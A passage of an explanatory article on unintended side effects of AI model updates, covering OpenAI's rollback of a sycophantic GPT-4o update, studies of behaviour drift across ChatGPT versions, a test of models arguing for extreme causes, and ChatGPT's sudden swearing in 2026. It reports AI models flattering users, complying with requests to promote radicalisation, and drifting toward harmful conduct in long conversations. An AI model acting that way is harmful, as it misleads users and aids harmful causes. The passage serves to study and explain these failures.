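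The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model and said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they had not been looking for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the fault was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. The faulty weights were still in place, so on Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This removed the faulty weights without anyone having to know which change was responsible. Rolling back GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would not have removed its goblin habit, because GPT-5.4 had it too.

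A rollback also discards an update's improvements. Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there were "some very good parts". He blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the problem, but OpenAI withdrew only the latest. If he was right, the restored version may have kept some of the fault.

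Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model with one of the changes left out, so the explanation remains what the company called an early assessment. It is less well supported than the explanation for the goblins, where OpenAI could point to a particular reward and training examples.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch. The tests apply to every later update, not just to one model. But the tendency to agree too readily still needed attention over a year later. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an August 2026 update whose improvements include offering a correction when simply agreeing would not be useful.

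### Successes and faults that nobody reports

The goblin case is good evidence that an effect of training can spread far beyond its target, and that a developer with access to the rewards and the data can trace it. Neither case helps to estimate how often training has such side effects, because a company has good reason to explain a fault that the public has noticed but little reason to write about a correction that worked. If OpenAI made 1,000 fixes and published reports on two that went wrong, readers could not tell from those reports whether two fixes had side effects or 200 did.

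Outside researchers sometimes find improvements by testing for them. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent commercial models to argue for harmful causes such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini had got worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A collection of public post-mortems would miss both trends, but the test can't identify the changes in training that produced them.

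Faults also go unreported because many are hard to find. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) observe in *WeirdChat* that surprising behaviours have become harder to find as models improve and often appear only after widespread use. Their automated search found more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour in simulated conversations. A developer could run a similar search before and after a fix to look for side effects that nobody had thought to test for.

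### Different models behind one name

Comparing versions on the same tests also avoids the bias towards publicly embarrassing failures, and researchers have done this with ChatGPT since its first year. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. On questions that require several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 declined, so on both tasks a forecast for one model based on how the other had changed would have been wrong.

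The same version also gives some different answers when asked again. Chen and colleagues measured this disagreement too, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. Such variation is far too small to explain a fall of 33 points.

Still, a large change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always answers "composite" scores 50%, whether it has lost the ability to check a number or has only stopped checking. The original study hints at the second possibility, because it identifies a decline in following users' instructions as a factor behind many of the changes. Both models also made more formatting mistakes when writing code in June, and a correct program can fail an automatic test if the reply surrounds it with stray text.

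To tell a lost habit from a lost ability, researchers have to try other prompts or retrain the model briefly, as Jain and colleagues did when they quickly restored the old skill in their letter-counting models. The difference matters to a developer choosing a fix, because a habit is usually easier to restore. It makes little difference to a user whose software relied on the March answers, since the model has become less predictable either way.

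Tu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, tracked ChatGPT's test scores month by month. Its score on one reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Its score for recognising emotions rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then dropped to 25.10% in September. The largest changes were abrupt, one between March and April and another between June and July, and the researchers inferred from them that OpenAI had switched versions. They had to guess from test scores when the model was updated, and had even less evidence of why.

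The problem has continued in newer models. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that the provider can reassign to an updated version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The same paper objects that none of these studies states how small a change it could have detected. A report of "no change" might therefore mean only that the test was too coarse.

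### Why ChatGPT began to swear

In August 2026, many users noticed ChatGPT swearing, and nobody outside OpenAI could establish whether the company had intended it. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, the journalist Graham Barlow recounts that he was discussing a television series with the assistant when it used a strong swear word to describe a character. Barlow had written nothing stronger than "God damn" before that. Colleagues and strangers online had also seen ChatGPT swear, and other users found swear words in recipes.

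A new model may have caused the surge, which roughly coincided with OpenAI's switch from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free users, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*. OpenAI declined to comment. When it announced the change, it promised more reliable facts and a more consistent tone, and did not mention swearing. The swearing could have been a side effect of training for a more natural style, much as the goblins were a side effect of training for a playful one, but outsiders could not inspect the training rewards to check.

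Another explanation is that OpenAI allowed the swearing. Under the company's Model Spec, ChatGPT avoids swear words by default, but context can override this even if the user doesn't explicitly ask for swearing, for instance when they ask it to talk like a pirate. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* suggests that the assistant was adapting to the way its users speak. This fits the account of a user who told Business Insider that ChatGPT had started to mirror her swearing. But such adaptation doesn't explain why so many people noticed in the same month. Phonandroid dates the latest Model Spec to 18 August, and the surge began earlier that month, so publishing that version can't have started it. OpenAI could still have trained the model on a draft, or an earlier version could already have allowed swearing.

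A researcher could have narrowed this down by sending the same polite prompts to the old and new models hundreds of times, then repeating the test with prompts that contain swear words. If the new model swore more only in reply to swearing, it had become more inclined to mirror its users. If it also swore more in reply to polite prompts, its general style had changed. But the test needed both models, and OpenAI was replacing the old default in ChatGPT. The name GPT-5.6 Luna was also ambiguous, because the August version ran in ordinary chats while the July version stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). Even a clear result would not have shown whether OpenAI wanted the change.

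A similar pattern in a later count could easily suggest the wrong explanation. Vals, a firm that analyses AI models, found that models trained after July 2026 swore more readily than earlier ones, as Hindustan Times' *LLMs are developing filthy mouths* reports. This seems to match what ChatGPT's users had seen, but 88 of the 102 models never swore, and almost all the swearing was in the models' written reasoning, which users often don't see. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) adds that attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, guesses that developers now train models on harder tasks, on which they get stuck more often, but this would not explain a swear word in a recipe for green onions.
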